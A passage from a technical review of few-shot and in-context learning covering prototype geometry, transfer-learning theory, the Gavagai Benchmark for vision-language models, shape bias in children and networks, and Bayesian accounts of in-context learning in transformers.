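where SNR stands for signal-to-noise ratio and H(x) is the probability that a draw from a standard normal distribution exceeds x. The top line measures how much closer the new picture is, on average, to the right prototype than to the wrong one. The bottom line measures how much that margin varies with the particular pictures.

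In a worked example, two clouds have equal radius and a dimension of 35, about what Sorscher and colleagues measured in the trained network. The other values, S = 0.7 and both overlaps 0.016, are invented to come close to the reported averages. With one picture from each cloud, the numerator is 0.35 and the denominator is √(0.0286 + 0.016 + 0.016), or 0.246.

| Pictures per category | 1/(m·D_a) | O_b/m | O_a | SNR | Predicted accuracy |
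|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0286 | 0.0160 | 0.016 | 1.42 | 92.3% |
| 5 | 0.0057 | 0.0032 | 0.016 | 2.22 | 98.7% |
| unlimited | 0 | 0 | 0.016 | 2.77 | 99.7% |

A signal of 0.7 means that the two centres are closer to each other than a typical picture is to its own centre. In two dimensions, such clouds of pictures would overlap too much to separate. They are separable here because the variation is spread over many directions, with very little of it along the line between the centres. With one example, the prototype is that example, and both it and the new picture deviate from the centre in different ways. In a space with few dimensions, the two deviations may point in similar or opposite directions, which makes the distance between the pictures unpredictable. With many dimensions, they are nearly always close to perpendicular, so the distance hardly varies. If the dimension in the example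 were 5 and everything else stayed the same, accuracy from one picture would fall to about 77%.

The advantage of high-dimensional clouds is specific to learning from few examples. Li, Sorscher and Sompolinsky (2024), in *Representations and generalization in artificial and brain neural networks*, contrast this with keeping many familiar categories apart, where low-dimensional clouds are better. The ideal representation for known categories is therefore slightly different from the ideal one for new categories.

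The radius term explains why the prototype rule can recognise one category much better than the other. If *a*'s pictures vary more than *b*'s, the term is negative, and the rule assigns too many pictures of *a* to *b*. Given one picture each of two flowers, prairie gentian and plumbago, the rule recognised new prairie gentians 87% of the time and new plumbagos only 44% of the time, which is worse than guessing. One picture of a plumbago doesn't show how much plumbagos vary. The marbles learner of Kemp and colleagues could have formed an expectation about that variation from earlier categories, but the prototype rule has no such expectation.

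The formula's predictions closely matched the measured errors in ResNet50. They also held for recordings from the visual cortex of macaques, where the prototype rule reached 84% accuracy from five examples on a set of 64 synthetic objects, compared with 93% for ResNet50. Brains and networks seem to improve classification in different ways, though. St-Yves, Kay and Naselaris (2024), in *Variation in the geometry of concept manifolds across human visual cortex*, found that some regions of the human visual cortex support better classification than others because the centres lie further apart. In most layers of artificial networks, the improvement comes from higher dimension.

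### Errors that more examples leave in place

The only noise left in the bottom row of the table is O_a, which comes from the new picture rather than the examples, so more examples don't reduce it. Avidan, Lee and Sompolinsky (2026), in *Sparse Prototype Code Underlies Classification and Prediction Across Modalities*, show how much of the remaining error in current models comes from this noise. Their study is not few-shot, because they computed prototypes from large numbers of examples. They also made the task much harder by requiring the prototype rule to choose among all the categories at once. With the vision model DINOv3 and 1,000 categories, the rule was right 85.5% of the time.

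They then rotated each category's cloud at random around its own centre, which changes the directions in which the pictures vary but not the centres or radii. Accuracy rose to 100%, so the errors had come from variation towards other categories' centres. For any one category, only a few rivals mattered. Avidan and colleagues found the same pattern in audio and language models. In the language model Qwen3-32B, where the categories were words to be predicted, the main rivals of "cookie" were "food" and "delicious", and those of "head" were "face" and "hand".

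How well a prototype works therefore depends partly on which concepts the model represents close together. The model may still contain the information needed to separate them. Sorscher and colleagues point out that a more flexible linear classifier can learn which directions to discount if it has enough examples. Five pictures are too few to estimate those directions, so the learner has to use the model's arrangement of concepts as it is.

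### From objects to relations

New object categories resemble what image networks train on, but it is less obvious that a similar method should work for abstract relations. Shang, Kreiman and Sompolinsky (2025), in *Unraveling the Geometry of Visual Relational Reasoning*, used rows of three panels that follow a rule such as "the shape stays constant". They trained four kinds of network on 35 rules and held out five others. To test learning from a single example, they gave the network one row that followed a held-out rule and had it choose which of two other rows followed the same rule. The network chose the row whose representation was nearer to that of the first.

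All four networks did better than chance. The best was the Scattering Compositional Learner, which applies one shared relation module to every attribute. On questions that 25 people also answered, its error rate was 26.8% and theirs was 27.0%. Nearly the same geometrical formula predicted the networks' errors, and training on the 35 rules had improved the geometry of the five unseen rules. The networks had all trained on the same rules, so their different results show that architecture clearly mattered here, unlike in the coati experiment.

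The unseen rules shared elements with the trained ones. For example, a network that had not trained on "constant shape" might have trained on "constant number" and on other rules about shape, so it needed only a new combination of familiar elements. Shang and colleagues also found that the networks squeezed the unseen rules into the few directions that best separated the trained ones. This pushes the centres apart but loses some dimension. It works as long as those directions are adequate for describing the unfamiliar rules.

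### What the training tasks never needed

Learning theorists have made this condition precise. Du, Hu and colleagues (2020), in *Few-Shot Learning via Learning the Representation, Provably*, consider inputs made of d numbers and a collection of tasks that all depend on the same k features of the input, where k is much smaller than d. Each task weights the features differently. The learner first works out the features from N examples spread over many training tasks. It then freezes them and uses n examples of a new task to find that task's weights. In the simplest case, where each feature is a weighted sum of the inputs, the expected extra error on the new task is at most about

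σ² × (k·d/N + k/n)

where σ² is the variance of the noise in the answers. (This omits constants, logarithms and a factor for how well the training inputs cover the new ones.) Learning the new task from scratch gives about σ² × d/n. Suppose d = 10,000, k = 20 and σ² = 1, with ten million training examples and 200 new ones. The shared features give 0.02 + 0.1 = 0.12, against 50 from scratch. The number of new examples needed falls from the order of d to the order of k.

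ResNet50 has 2,048 features, so a sample on the order of k would be thousands of pictures, yet five were enough. The theorem has to hold for every possible weighting of the features. Real categories of animals and flowers are much easier to learn because their pictures cluster, and the prototype rule uses that clustering. Du and colleagues also prove a version that allows many features, provided the training tasks mostly rely on a few combinations of them, which is probably closer to what happens in a real network.

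Their guarantee requires that the training tasks together use all k features, and that the new task's inputs vary only in ways the training inputs did. Tripuraneni, Jordan and Jin (2020), in *On the Theory of Transfer Learning*, extend the result to more general tasks and quantify the first condition, which they call task diversity. If no training task depended on a feature, nothing in the training data distinguishes it from a spurious one. They write that when a new task needs that feature, "transfer learning will not be possible".

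Suppose, for example, that there are two unrelated features, each with a variance of 1, and that every training task depended only on the first. The correct answers in the new task are 0.6 times the first feature plus 0.8 times the second. If the frozen representation kept only the first feature, the learner can at best find the 0.6. The second feature contributes 0.8², or 64%, of the variance in the answers, and that part stays unexplained however many examples the learner sees. More examples also didn't help Xu and Tenenbaum's learner when it lacked the concept "dog".

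Most real cases will be less extreme. The bound of Tripuraneni and colleagues divides the error left over from training by the diversity of the training tasks, so a network can still learn a feature that those tasks used only occasionally, given more training data. A network may also preserve a feature that none of its training tasks required, although the theorem does not guarantee this. Engineers can unfreeze the weights and learn the missing feature from the new task, but they then lose the advantage of needing fewer examples.

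Rarely used features may be weak in a good few-shot learner. Wakhloo, Slatton and Chung (2024), in *Neural population geometry and optimal coding of tasks with shared latent structure*, calculated the best representation for a family of tasks that depend on the same hidden variables. When examples are scarce, this representation shrinks the variables that carry little information about most of the tasks, and it expands them again as examples become plentiful. In their model, a representation that is ideal for learning typical tasks from a few examples is therefore poor for the occasional task that depends mainly on the shrunken variables.

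### Similarity to human judgements

People choose the categories in these tests, so a network that finds the same things alike as people do might be expected to learn them faster. Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023), in *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning*, predicted something more complicated. They imagine a teacher who describes a new object by answering questions of the form "is it more like this or more like that?" The student interprets the answers using its own sense of likeness, which disagrees with the teacher's in a fraction ε of cases. Each answer then carries

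1 + ε log₂ ε + (1 − ε) log₂(1 − ε)

bits of usable information. With no disagreement this is one full bit. At 10% disagreement it is 0.53 bits, so the student needs nearly twice as many answers, and at 25% it needs more than five times as many. At 50% the answers are useless. Beyond that they become informative again, because a student who knows that most answers are reversed for it can reverse them back. Few-shot performance should therefore be good at both extremes of similarity and worst in the middle.

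To test this, Sucholutsky and Griffiths compared 491 image networks with more than 425,000 similarity judgements from 1,200 people. The networks most like people were the best few-shot learners on everyday photographs, and those least like people did better than those in between. The squared distance of a network's similarity to people from the average accounted for about 20% of the variation in how well networks learned from one example. The relation was weaker for pictures of clothing and weaker still for handwritten digits, which look nothing like the pictures that people had judged.

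The evidence for the upper end is more convincing than the explanation of the lower end. The theory predicts the worst performance at 50% disagreement, but the statistical test measured distance from the average network, which is a different point. All the networks in the BEiT family combined very low similarity with high few-shot performance. They may have had useful features that people don't rely on, without any reversal.

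Comparing existing networks also cannot show that similarity to people caused the better learning. *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (2024) tests this more directly by tuning pretrained vision models towards human similarity judgements and comparing their few-shot performance on eight datasets before and after. It also notes that moving the representations of image-and-text models into a space fitted to human judgements can beat methods designed for few-shot learning. This makes it more likely that similarity to people improves learning, at least for categories that people find natural. Sucholutsky and Griffiths expect no such benefit in areas like protein folding, where human judgements of similarity help little with the task.

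## Finding which property an example illustrates

The rule for learning "coati" from five pictures used one overall measure of similarity. That works when a new word names a kind of animal, but the same five pictures could also illustrate "furry" or "ring-tailed", so a learner has to work out which property they are meant to show. Quine's child had the same problem with a red ball, which is an example of both "ball" and "red".

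A learner can fall back on a default expectation, as young children do when they assume that a new name goes with an object's shape. It can also use negative examples, things the word does not apply to. In *What Makes a Gavagai?*, Ogata, Nishimura and Nakashima (2026) used their Gavagai Benchmark, named after Quine's rabbit example, to test how well vision-language models, which take in both images and text, can use negative examples.

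In the synthetic part of the benchmark, each picture shows an animal with one of eight shapes, one of five surface textures and one of five patterns. An image generator produced combinations that don't exist in nature, such as a camel with feathers, and human checkers discarded the pictures that came out wrong. The model sees one positive picture and one to five negative ones, and must say whether a new picture is positive or negative.

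### Eliminating candidates by hand

Suppose the positive picture shows a camel with feathers and no markings. The concept might be any one of these three attributes or any combination of them, which makes seven candidates. The negative picture shows a horse, also with feathers and no markings. This rules out every candidate that the horse fits, namely feathers, no markings, and the two together.

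| Candidate concept | After the negative | If a single attribute defines the concept | Covers a striped camel with scales? |
|---|---|---|---|
| camel | remains | remains | yes |
| feathered | ruled out | | no |
| plain | ruled out | | no |
| feathered and plain | ruled out | | no |
| feathered camel | remains | ruled out | no |
| plain camel | remains | ruled out | no |
| plain feathered camel | remains | ruled out | no |

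One negative example leaves four candidate concepts, and further negatives cannot rule out any of them. If the concept is "camel", no negative shows a camel, so none can rule out "feathered camel". A second positive example, such as a striped camel with scales, would leave only "camel", but the benchmark never gives one. The assumption that one attribute defines the concept therefore has to come from the prompt or the learner.

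The score depends heavily on this assumption. Each set of examples comes with eight new pictures. Two share only the defining attribute with the positive picture, and the other six lack it. Ogata and colleagues report balanced accuracy, the average of accuracy on positives and accuracy on negatives, so guessing gives 0.5. A learner that gave the four remaining candidates equal weight would reject the striped camel, because three of the four rule it out. It would also reject every other picture, and so score 0.5.

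The size principle of Xu and Tenenbaum, which favours narrower meanings, makes "camel" even less likely. Of the 8 × 5 × 5 = 200 combinations of attributes, "camel" covers 25, "feathered camel" and "plain camel" cover 5 each, and "plain feathered camel" covers 1. If the positive picture were a random draw from the concept, the likelihoods would be 1/25, 1/5, 1/5 and 1. With equal priors, "camel" would then have a probability of about 3%, and it would need 35 times the prior of each rival to reach 50%. The pictures are not random draws, so a learner need not reason this way, but anyone who answers "camel" is still relying on a strong preference for simple concepts.

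The negatives in this example rule out both "feathered" and "plain" at once. In a harder version, each negative rules out only one alternative. If the positive is a horse with scales and cow patches, a squirrel with scales rules out "scaly" and a camel with cow patches rules out "cow-patched". To arrive at "horse", the learner has to combine the two negatives and also assume that the answer is a single attribute, because neither negative rules out "scaly with cow patches".

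Models need both the positive picture and the negative ones. When Ogata and colleagues showed 16 open-weight models (whose weights anyone can download) only one or the other, none scored above 0.58.

### Naming the categories

The simplest prompt in the benchmark only labels the pictures positive or negative. A fuller prompt adds that one hidden rule explains the labels, that the animals differ in shape, texture and pattern, and that the rule depends on exactly one of these. The fuller prompt is close to Wittgenstein's "This colour is called 'sepia'", since it supplies the general terms and leaves the rest to be learned from the examples. The table compares both prompts with a staged procedure that names no categories.

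| Model | Labels only | Categories named | Staged procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 0.714 | 0.886 | not run |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 0.748 | 0.904 | not run |
| Qwen3-VL 32B | 0.551 | 0.659 | 0.693 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.605 | 0.671 | 0.658 |
| InternVL3.5 38B | 0.584 | 0.617 | 0.660 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 0.570 | 0.563 | 0.606 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 0.520 | 0.505 | 0.601 |
| InternVL3.5 8B | 0.535 | 0.522 | 0.601 |

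With the categories named, the two commercial models, from OpenAI and Google, closed about three fifths of the gap between their original scores and a perfect one. The three large open models improved by 3 to 11 points, and the three small ones did slightly worse. Ogata and colleagues conclude that even the best current models have trouble working out for themselves which kinds of property to consider.

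The comparison doesn't quite establish this, because the fuller prompt includes two hints, the general terms and the fact that one attribute defines the concept. The second is the assumption that settled the camel example. To save money, Ogata and colleagues ran the commercial models only on the plainest prompt and the fuller one, so these results don't show how much GPT-6.1 Terra and Gemini 4 Argon gained from each hint.

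For the six open models in the table, Ogata and colleagues tested the hints separately. Gemma 4 31B scored 0.631 with a prompt that mentions only that there is a hidden rule. Naming the categories while allowing combinations raised its score to 0.656, but revealing only that a single property matters lowered it to 0.593. Qwen3-VL 32B rose from 0.590 to 0.628 with the categories, 0.619 with the single property and 0.659 with both. Neither hint made much difference for InternVL3.5 38B. The general terms therefore seem to help some models even without the other hint, but only by a few points. Listing all 18 possible shapes, textures and patterns brought no consistent further gain.

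### Letting the model find the categories

The staged procedure is evidence against the idea that someone has to supply the general terms. In separate calls, the same model describes each example, lists up to four aspects in which the examples differ, and proposes up to five rules. It then checks each rule against each example with a yes-or-no question. The procedure uses the rule that fits best to decide whether the new picture is positive.

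The procedure beat the fuller prompt on two of the three large open models and on all three small ones, even though it never tells the model about shape, texture or pattern. These models evidently had usable general terms but didn't apply them when they answered directly. In a separate test that supports this, Ogata and colleagues asked Qwen3-VL 32B to pick the attributes of single pictures from a list, and it got the shape right 99% of the time, the texture 91% and the pattern 79%. It had the concepts, yet it scored only 0.551 on the plainest prompt.

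The procedure may supply part of the other hint, though. It has the model write each rule as one checkable statement, such as "the animal is covered in sheep wool", and keeps only the best. This format encourages simple rules, although a rule could combine several attributes. Splitting the task into separate calls also seems to matter. Results were mixed when a single prompt asked the model to describe the pictures, work out what distinguished the positive one and then answer. InternVL3.5 38B did worse with that prompt than with the plainest one.

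### Errors of perception and errors of reasoning

A model can fail on this benchmark because it misreads the pictures or because it eliminates the wrong candidates. To tell these apart, Ogata and colleagues replaced the pictures with written descriptions, such as "shape: horse, texture: sheep wool, pattern: plain". They did this only for the open models, and kept the prompt that contains both hints.

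| Model | Pictures | Model's own descriptions | Correct descriptions | Own descriptions, perfect elimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL 32B | 0.659 | 0.714 | 0.777 | 0.828 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.671 | 0.719 | 0.849 | 0.793 |
| InternVL3.5 38B | 0.617 | 0.681 | 0.959 | 0.718 |

InternVL3.5 38B reasons almost perfectly from correct descriptions, so most of its errors come from misreading the pictures. Qwen3-VL 32B gains more from having a program do the elimination than from correct descriptions, so reasoning is its bigger weakness. Gemma 4 31B has trouble with both, and gains somewhat more from correct descriptions.

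The same tests help explain why the small models gained nothing from the named categories. Qwen3-VL 8B and Gemma 4 E4B applied the rule perfectly once they were told it, but they could not infer it even from correct descriptions, scoring 0.610 and 0.578. InternVL3.5 8B reasoned fairly well from correct descriptions, scoring 0.824, but it recognised the right texture in only 44% of pictures. General terms are of little use to a learner that cannot carry out the elimination or cannot recognise the properties the terms cover.

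Combining several negatives was the hardest part of the reasoning. Given correct descriptions, Gemma 4 31B scored 0.954 when each negative ruled out both rivals, but 0.717 when each ruled out only one. The commercial models hardly had this problem. With pictures and the fuller prompt, GPT-6.1 Terra's score fell only from 0.896 to 0.874, and Gemini 4 Argon's from 0.906 to 0.902.

### Newly described species

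The other part of the benchmark uses photographs of 297 species that biologists have formally described since 2025, nearly all of them animals. The names of these species are unlikely to appear in the models' training data. Each test has one picture of the new species and three negatives, which range from distant relatives in the same phylum to close ones in the same genus. The prompt contains only the labels.

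On average, GPT-6.1 Terra scored 0.862 and Gemini 4 Argon 0.852, and several open models did about as well, including Gemma 4 12B at 0.861. Scores depended heavily on how closely the animals were related. GPT-6.1 Terra scored 0.975 when the other animals shared only a phylum with the new species, and 0.757 when they shared its genus. The familiar concept "frog" is enough to tell a new frog from a turtle, but telling a new jumping spider from others in its genus may depend on a marking that has no common name.

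For these photographs, the staged procedure uses cropped image parts instead of verbal rules. In one case the model picked out a barbel (a whisker-like feeler near a fish's mouth), which the negatives lacked, and then classified all the new pictures correctly. But the procedure didn't help at the genus level, and it lowered InternVL3.5 38B's score there from 0.734 to 0.654. Ogata and colleagues attribute this to perception, which is plausible, because a model cannot propose a difference it doesn't detect. Some errors may be unavoidable, since three negatives may not be enough to identify a species. More negatives generally helped, especially with close relatives.

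### Shape as the default guess

Ogata and colleagues also tested three frozen image encoders, networks that represent pictures but cannot reason about rules. The researchers counted a new picture as positive if it was closer to the positive example than it was, on average, to the negatives. The positive example and the new pictures stayed the same whichever attribute defined the concept.

| Model | Shape | Texture | Pattern |
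|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.721 | 0.561 | 0.541 |
| DINOv2 | 0.746 | 0.530 | 0.547 |
| SigLIP | 0.703 | 0.603 | 0.539 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 0.938 | 0.907 | 0.812 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 0.962 | 0.929 | 0.820 |

Similarity in these encoders depends mostly on shape, and when texture or pattern defines the concept they do little better than guessing. The two commercial models can largely override this, although shape is still the easiest property for them too. But "shape" in this benchmark also includes which animal is shown, so an encoder that has learned to tell cats from camels will do well on it without being especially sensitive to outlines.

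Children show a similar preference, which psychologists call the shape bias. From about the age of two, they tend to extend a new object's name to things with the same shape rather than the same size, colour or texture. Tartaglini, Vong and Lake (2022), in *A Developmentally-Inspired Examination of Shape versus Texture Bias in Machines*, trace the standard test for this bias to a 1988 study by Barbara Landau, Linda Smith and Susan Jones.

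Children appear to acquire this bias from the words they learn. Most early nouns, such as "ball" and "spoon", name solid things that are alike in shape, according to *Coordination of Caregiver Naming and Children's Exploration of Solid Objects*. The training study that Kemp and colleagues modelled, in which 17-month-olds learned names for categories organised by shape, suggests that vocabulary helps cause the bias. Infants can also learn to extend names to objects with the same function, according to *Beyond the Shape of Things*. *Relation between dimensional distinctiveness and comparison format* reports that comparing several examples helps preschoolers find a less obvious shared property, such as texture.

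Ritter, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Cognitive Psychology for Deep Neural Networks*, gave a version of the children's test to Inception, an image network pretrained on a large collection of labelled photographs called ImageNet. They showed it a new object and two others with different labels, one matching the new object in shape and the other in colour. They gave the new object the label of whichever was nearer in the network's representation. The shape match was nearer 68% of the time on photographs from a psychology laboratory and 97% on pictures from the web. They also trained a second network to learn from one example, using Inception's frozen representation, and it had almost the same bias towards shape as Inception.

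The shape bias developed during pretraining. Across 15 copies of Inception with different random starting weights, the average shape bias on the laboratory photographs rose from 45% early in training to 63% at the end. The final figures varied noticeably between copies, even though all 15 classified ordinary photographs about equally well. Two networks with the same architecture, the same training data and similar accuracy can therefore differ in how often they generalize a new word by shape.

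### Where the preference comes from

Those tests compared shape only with colour. In 2019, Robert Geirhos and colleagues made pictures that combined the shape of one thing with the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. People mostly classified the pictures by shape, while networks pretrained on ImageNet mostly classified them by texture. This looked like a basic difference between human and machine vision.

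*The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Hermann, Chen and Kornblith, 2019) traced much of this bias to how engineers prepare the training pictures. A common method crops each photograph at random, which often cuts off an object's outline but leaves its texture. A ResNet-50 trained this way chose shape in 19.5% of the cases in which it named either the right shape or the right texture. Cropping around the centre raised the share to 28.4%. With milder random cropping, distorted colours, blur, noise and longer training, it reached 62.2%. Replacing the network's convolutions with attention, a different way of combining information across a picture, changed little.

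Hermann and colleagues also found that networks which chose texture still represented shape. A simple classifier using the frozen middle layers of one such network, AlexNet, could identify the shape in these mixed pictures 78% of the time and the texture 66%. AlexNet therefore represented both properties but used texture to make its choice. Similarly, the open models that recognised textures in the Gavagai Benchmark failed to form rules about them.

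Some of the texture preference came from the test itself. In Geirhos and colleagues' pictures, the texture also covered the background. Tartaglini and colleagues repeated the comparison as psychologists test children, with one example and two possible matches. With the original backgrounds, a pretrained ResNet-50 chose the shape match 2% of the time. With white backgrounds, it chose shape slightly more often than texture, and most other networks clearly preferred shape. They then used unfamiliar shapes and textures at random positions. An untrained ResNet-50 was at chance, and the pretrained version chose shape more often, so the difference came from pretraining.

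In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) removed one kind of information from pictures at a time, rather than using pictures whose shape and texture conflict. A standard ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy when they smoothed away fine texture, but only 28% when they cut the picture into a grid of 36 squares and shuffled them, which destroys the shape of an object's parts. People kept 76%, as did CLIP, which was trained on captioned pictures. Networks trained on satellite images relied more on texture, and those trained on medical images relied more on colour. Which property a network relies on depends a great deal on what was useful in its training data. Language may also have an effect, since *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) reports that adding language guidance to an image encoder's training shifted it from texture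 towards shape.

*Learning Inductive Biases with Simple Neural Networks* (Feinman and Lake, 2018) shows this dependence in a simpler experiment, without natural photographs. It used a small network with 20 inputs each for shape, colour and texture. Before training, the network matched new objects by each property about a third of the time. After training on three examples of each of four categories that differed in shape, it matched entirely new objects by shape 80% of the time. Networks trained on colour categories acquired a colour bias instead, and needed even fewer examples. Learning a few words was enough to set which property the network used by default for later ones, although the inputs already separated the three properties. A version that learned from images needed more examples, and matched by shape 75% of the time after six examples of each of eight categories.

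Vision-language models also rely most on shape when they learn a name from a single picture. In *Would you still call this Dax?*, Tür, Kamath and colleagues (2026) showed five models an object with a made-up name, then increasingly altered versions of it, and asked whether the name still applied. Added parts, missing parts and changes of shape had the most effect on the answers of both the models and 30 human participants, while colour had less. The models were also worse at using a new name for a familiar object, such as "blomwich" for a chair.

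But the models extended the names too far. After ten of up to twenty rounds of removing parts or deforming the shape, people on average disagreed that the name still applied, while most models were neutral or agreed. When Tür and colleagues showed Qwen2-VL, one of the models, pairs of completely different objects, it accepted the same name for both in 30% of cases. These models are older than the best ones in the Gavagai Benchmark, and they saw no negative examples. A single positive example with a sensible default can indicate which property a name follows, but people also expect the name to stop applying at some point, and the models' responses showed much less of that limit.

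## In-context learning as choice among trained tasks

The models in the Gavagai Benchmark were pretrained on too much material for anyone to list what they had learned. When such a model does well with a few examples, it is hard to tell whether it picked out something it already knew or learned something new. Researchers can avoid this problem by training a small model only on tasks they design. Most of this work studies in-context learning in transformers, the architecture behind current language models.

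### Inferring a hidden concept

Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, proposed that in-context learning is a by-product of predicting text. The sentences in a document are usually related. A short biography, for instance, tends to give a name, then a nationality, then an occupation, so a model that identifies the text as a biography will predict the next word better. Suppose a prompt says that Albert Einstein was German and Mahatma Gandhi was Indian, and then starts a sentence about Marie Curie. The same ability should lead the model to predict a nationality and answer "Polish".

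Xie and colleagues call the hidden pattern behind a document its concept. A model that has learned the training text perfectly will predict as if it were averaging over all these concepts:

p(output | prompt) = the sum over concepts of p(output | concept, prompt) × p(concept | prompt)

This is Bayesian inference, as in Xu and Tenenbaum's account of word learning. If the examples put nearly all the probability on one concept, the model has in effect selected it. But nobody gives the network a list of concepts or a rule for updating probabilities. It behaves this way only because that is a good way to predict the training text.

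Prompts differ from ordinary text, however: biographies hardly ever jump from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi". Xie and colleagues proved that, with enough examples, the predictions still become as good as possible, provided each example contains more evidence about the concept than the unnatural joins between examples obscure. Longer examples help because the inputs, as well as the answers, provide evidence. The proof assumes that the prompt's concept is one of those that generated the training text.

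To test the theory, they generated 1,000 artificial documents from five concepts, each with its own probabilities for what follows what. Transformers trained on these documents became more accurate as the examples in the prompt became more numerous and longer. Accuracy also depended heavily on architecture. With the smallest vocabulary and 64 long examples, a 4-layer transformer reached 60% accuracy and a 16-layer one 85%, while an LSTM, an older type of network, reached 96% with fewer weights than either.

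When the training documents came from a single concept, extra examples in the prompt made no difference. In-context learning also failed when the prompts came from five concepts that were absent from training. The model could use examples to identify a trained concept but not to learn an untrained one, as expected if it gave untrained concepts a prior probability of zero. But a model trained on only five concepts has had little chance to learn what concepts are like in general.

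### From a list of rules to a kind of rule

*Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (Raventós, Paul and colleagues, 2023) trains each transformer only on a fixed set of randomly drawn tasks, then tests it on tasks outside that set. The paper varies the size of the set from a handful of tasks to about a million. Each task is a list of eight hidden weights. An example consists of eight numbers and their weighted sum, with random noise added, and the model has to predict the sum for new numbers from up to 15 examples.

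They compared the transformer with two ideal predictors:

- **Averaging over the trained tasks.** This predictor considers only the trained tasks. It weights each one in proportion to exp(−E/2σ²), where E is the task's total squared error on the examples and σ² is the variance of the noise, and then averages them.
- **Ridge regression.** This predictor can fit any linear task, with a mild preference for small weights. If there is only one hidden weight, its estimate is (sum of x·y) / (sum of x² + σ²), where x is an example's input and y its output.

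The averaging predictor and ridge regression are both Bayesian, but they have different priors. The averaging predictor gives every trained task the same probability and everything else zero. Ridge regression has a bell-curve prior over all possible weights.

Suppose there is one hidden weight, the only trained tasks are "multiply by 1" and "multiply by 2", and the new task is "multiply by 1.4". Every example happens to have an input of 1 and an output of 1.4, and σ² is 0.25, as in the experiments. The table shows each predictor's answer for an input of 10, where the correct answer is 14.

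| Examples seen | Probability of "multiply by 1" | Averaging predictor | Ridge regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 15.0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 14.0 | 11.2 |
| 4 | 0.83 | 11.7 | 13.2 |
| 16 | 0.998 | 10.0 | 13.8 |

Each example has a squared error of 0.16 under "multiply by 1" and 0.36 under "multiply by 2", so it multiplies the odds in favour of "multiply by 1" by about 1.5. The averaging predictor gives the correct answer after one example only because 1.4 lies near the middle of the two trained weights. Further examples increase the probability it assigns to the wrong task. It does better than ridge regression on tasks it was trained on. If the rule were "multiply by 1", it would answer 10.0 after four examples, while ridge regression would still answer 9.4.

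With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformers matched the averaging predictor, doing very well on trained tasks and badly on new ones. With more tasks, they began to diverge from it, and Raventós and colleagues found a threshold between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks. Further training on the same tasks brought a model closer to the averaging predictor below that threshold and closer to ridge regression above it. Above the threshold, the model also solved new tasks about as well as any predictor could. For a smaller transformer, the threshold was between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks, and training four times as long did not move it.

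This is surprising, because the averaging predictor has the lowest possible error on the training tasks. Above the threshold, the transformers did worse than that predictor on the training tasks and better on new ones. To test whether the transformers had simply memorized thousands of tasks imprecisely, Raventós and colleagues replaced each training task in the predictor with a narrow range of similar ones, using the width that worked best on new tasks. The transformers still outperformed this modified predictor.

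The threshold also depended on the model and how it was trained. Weight decay, which keeps a model's weights small during training, lowered the threshold but also reduced accuracy somewhat. Adding layers to the small model raised the threshold. When the number of hidden weights in each task went from 8 to 16 to 32, the threshold only doubled each time, although the space of possible tasks grows exponentially with that number.

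The training tasks were all linear, and their weights all came from the same bell curve. A model above the threshold behaves as if it had learned both facts. When the researchers drew the weights from a differently shaped distribution, the models learned the best predictor for that distribution instead. Such knowledge of what the tasks share is an overhypothesis, like the one about bags of marbles, and it serves as a general term, here "linear rule". So examples can teach a model a task that was not in its training, if the task is of a kind the model learned in training. The experiment doesn't show whether the same model could learn a curved rule from examples, since all the new tasks were linear too.

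### When the new tasks differ from the old

Two later theories cover the case where the tasks in the prompt come from a different distribution from the training tasks. Letey, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2025) derived an exact formula for the error of a simplified transformer on linear regression in *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning*. Much of the error depends on how well the two distributions match. Their measure roughly divides the variance of the new tasks in each direction by the variance of the training tasks in that direction. If the training tasks have a variance of 1.8 in one direction and 0.2 in another, new tasks that vary only in the second direction are nine times as badly matched as new tasks that vary by the same amount only in the first.

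Greater variety in the training tasks lowers the error when those tasks match well with the ones the model will face later, but when the match is poor, adding more tasks from the same distribution can increase the error. The measure of this match also predicted the errors of ordinary transformers. As with the guarantees for shared representations, it matters which features the training tasks used. The theory also implies, less intuitively, that training on exactly the distribution the model will face later is not always best.

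Azizian and Hasan (2026), in *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?*, separate two sources of error. A model may fail to identify the right task from the prompt, or it may have trained on too few tasks to predict well in general. They show that heavy-tailed training distributions, in which unusual tasks are fairly common, reduce the first error and increase the second. A standard bell curve produces a task more than five units from the centre about once in 1.7 million draws, while a typical heavy-tailed distribution (Student's t with three degrees of freedom) produces one about once in 65. A model trained on the heavy-tailed distribution is therefore better prepared for unusual tasks, but it needs more training tasks to learn the distribution.

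It isn't clear how to apply these results to language models because, as Raventós and colleagues point out, nobody knows how to divide a large body of text into tasks or count them. Still, the theories make it less surprising that some models learn a general kind of task while others, even after plenty of training, only learn to choose among the tasks they were trained on.

### Image models that switch between tasks

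Visual in-context learning seems to produce mostly the second outcome. The model receives a pair of images that shows a transformation, such as a noisy photograph and a clean version of it, and a new image to transform in the same way. *Quo Vadis, Visual In-Context Learning?* (Halady, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested six openly available models on 12 tasks and 14 datasets, in 106 combinations. It concluded that most of the models use the example to select one of the tasks they were trained on.

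The models' errors are the best evidence for this. Four of the six models, when given an example showing which colour to use for each category of image region, used the colours from their training instead. Painter, whose training included removing noise and brightening dark photographs, brightened noisy images instead of cleaning them when they were dark, as in medical scans and some underwater scenes. The example showed the right transformation, but the darkness seems to have triggered the wrong one. None of the models could learn from an example to rotate an image by 90 degrees.

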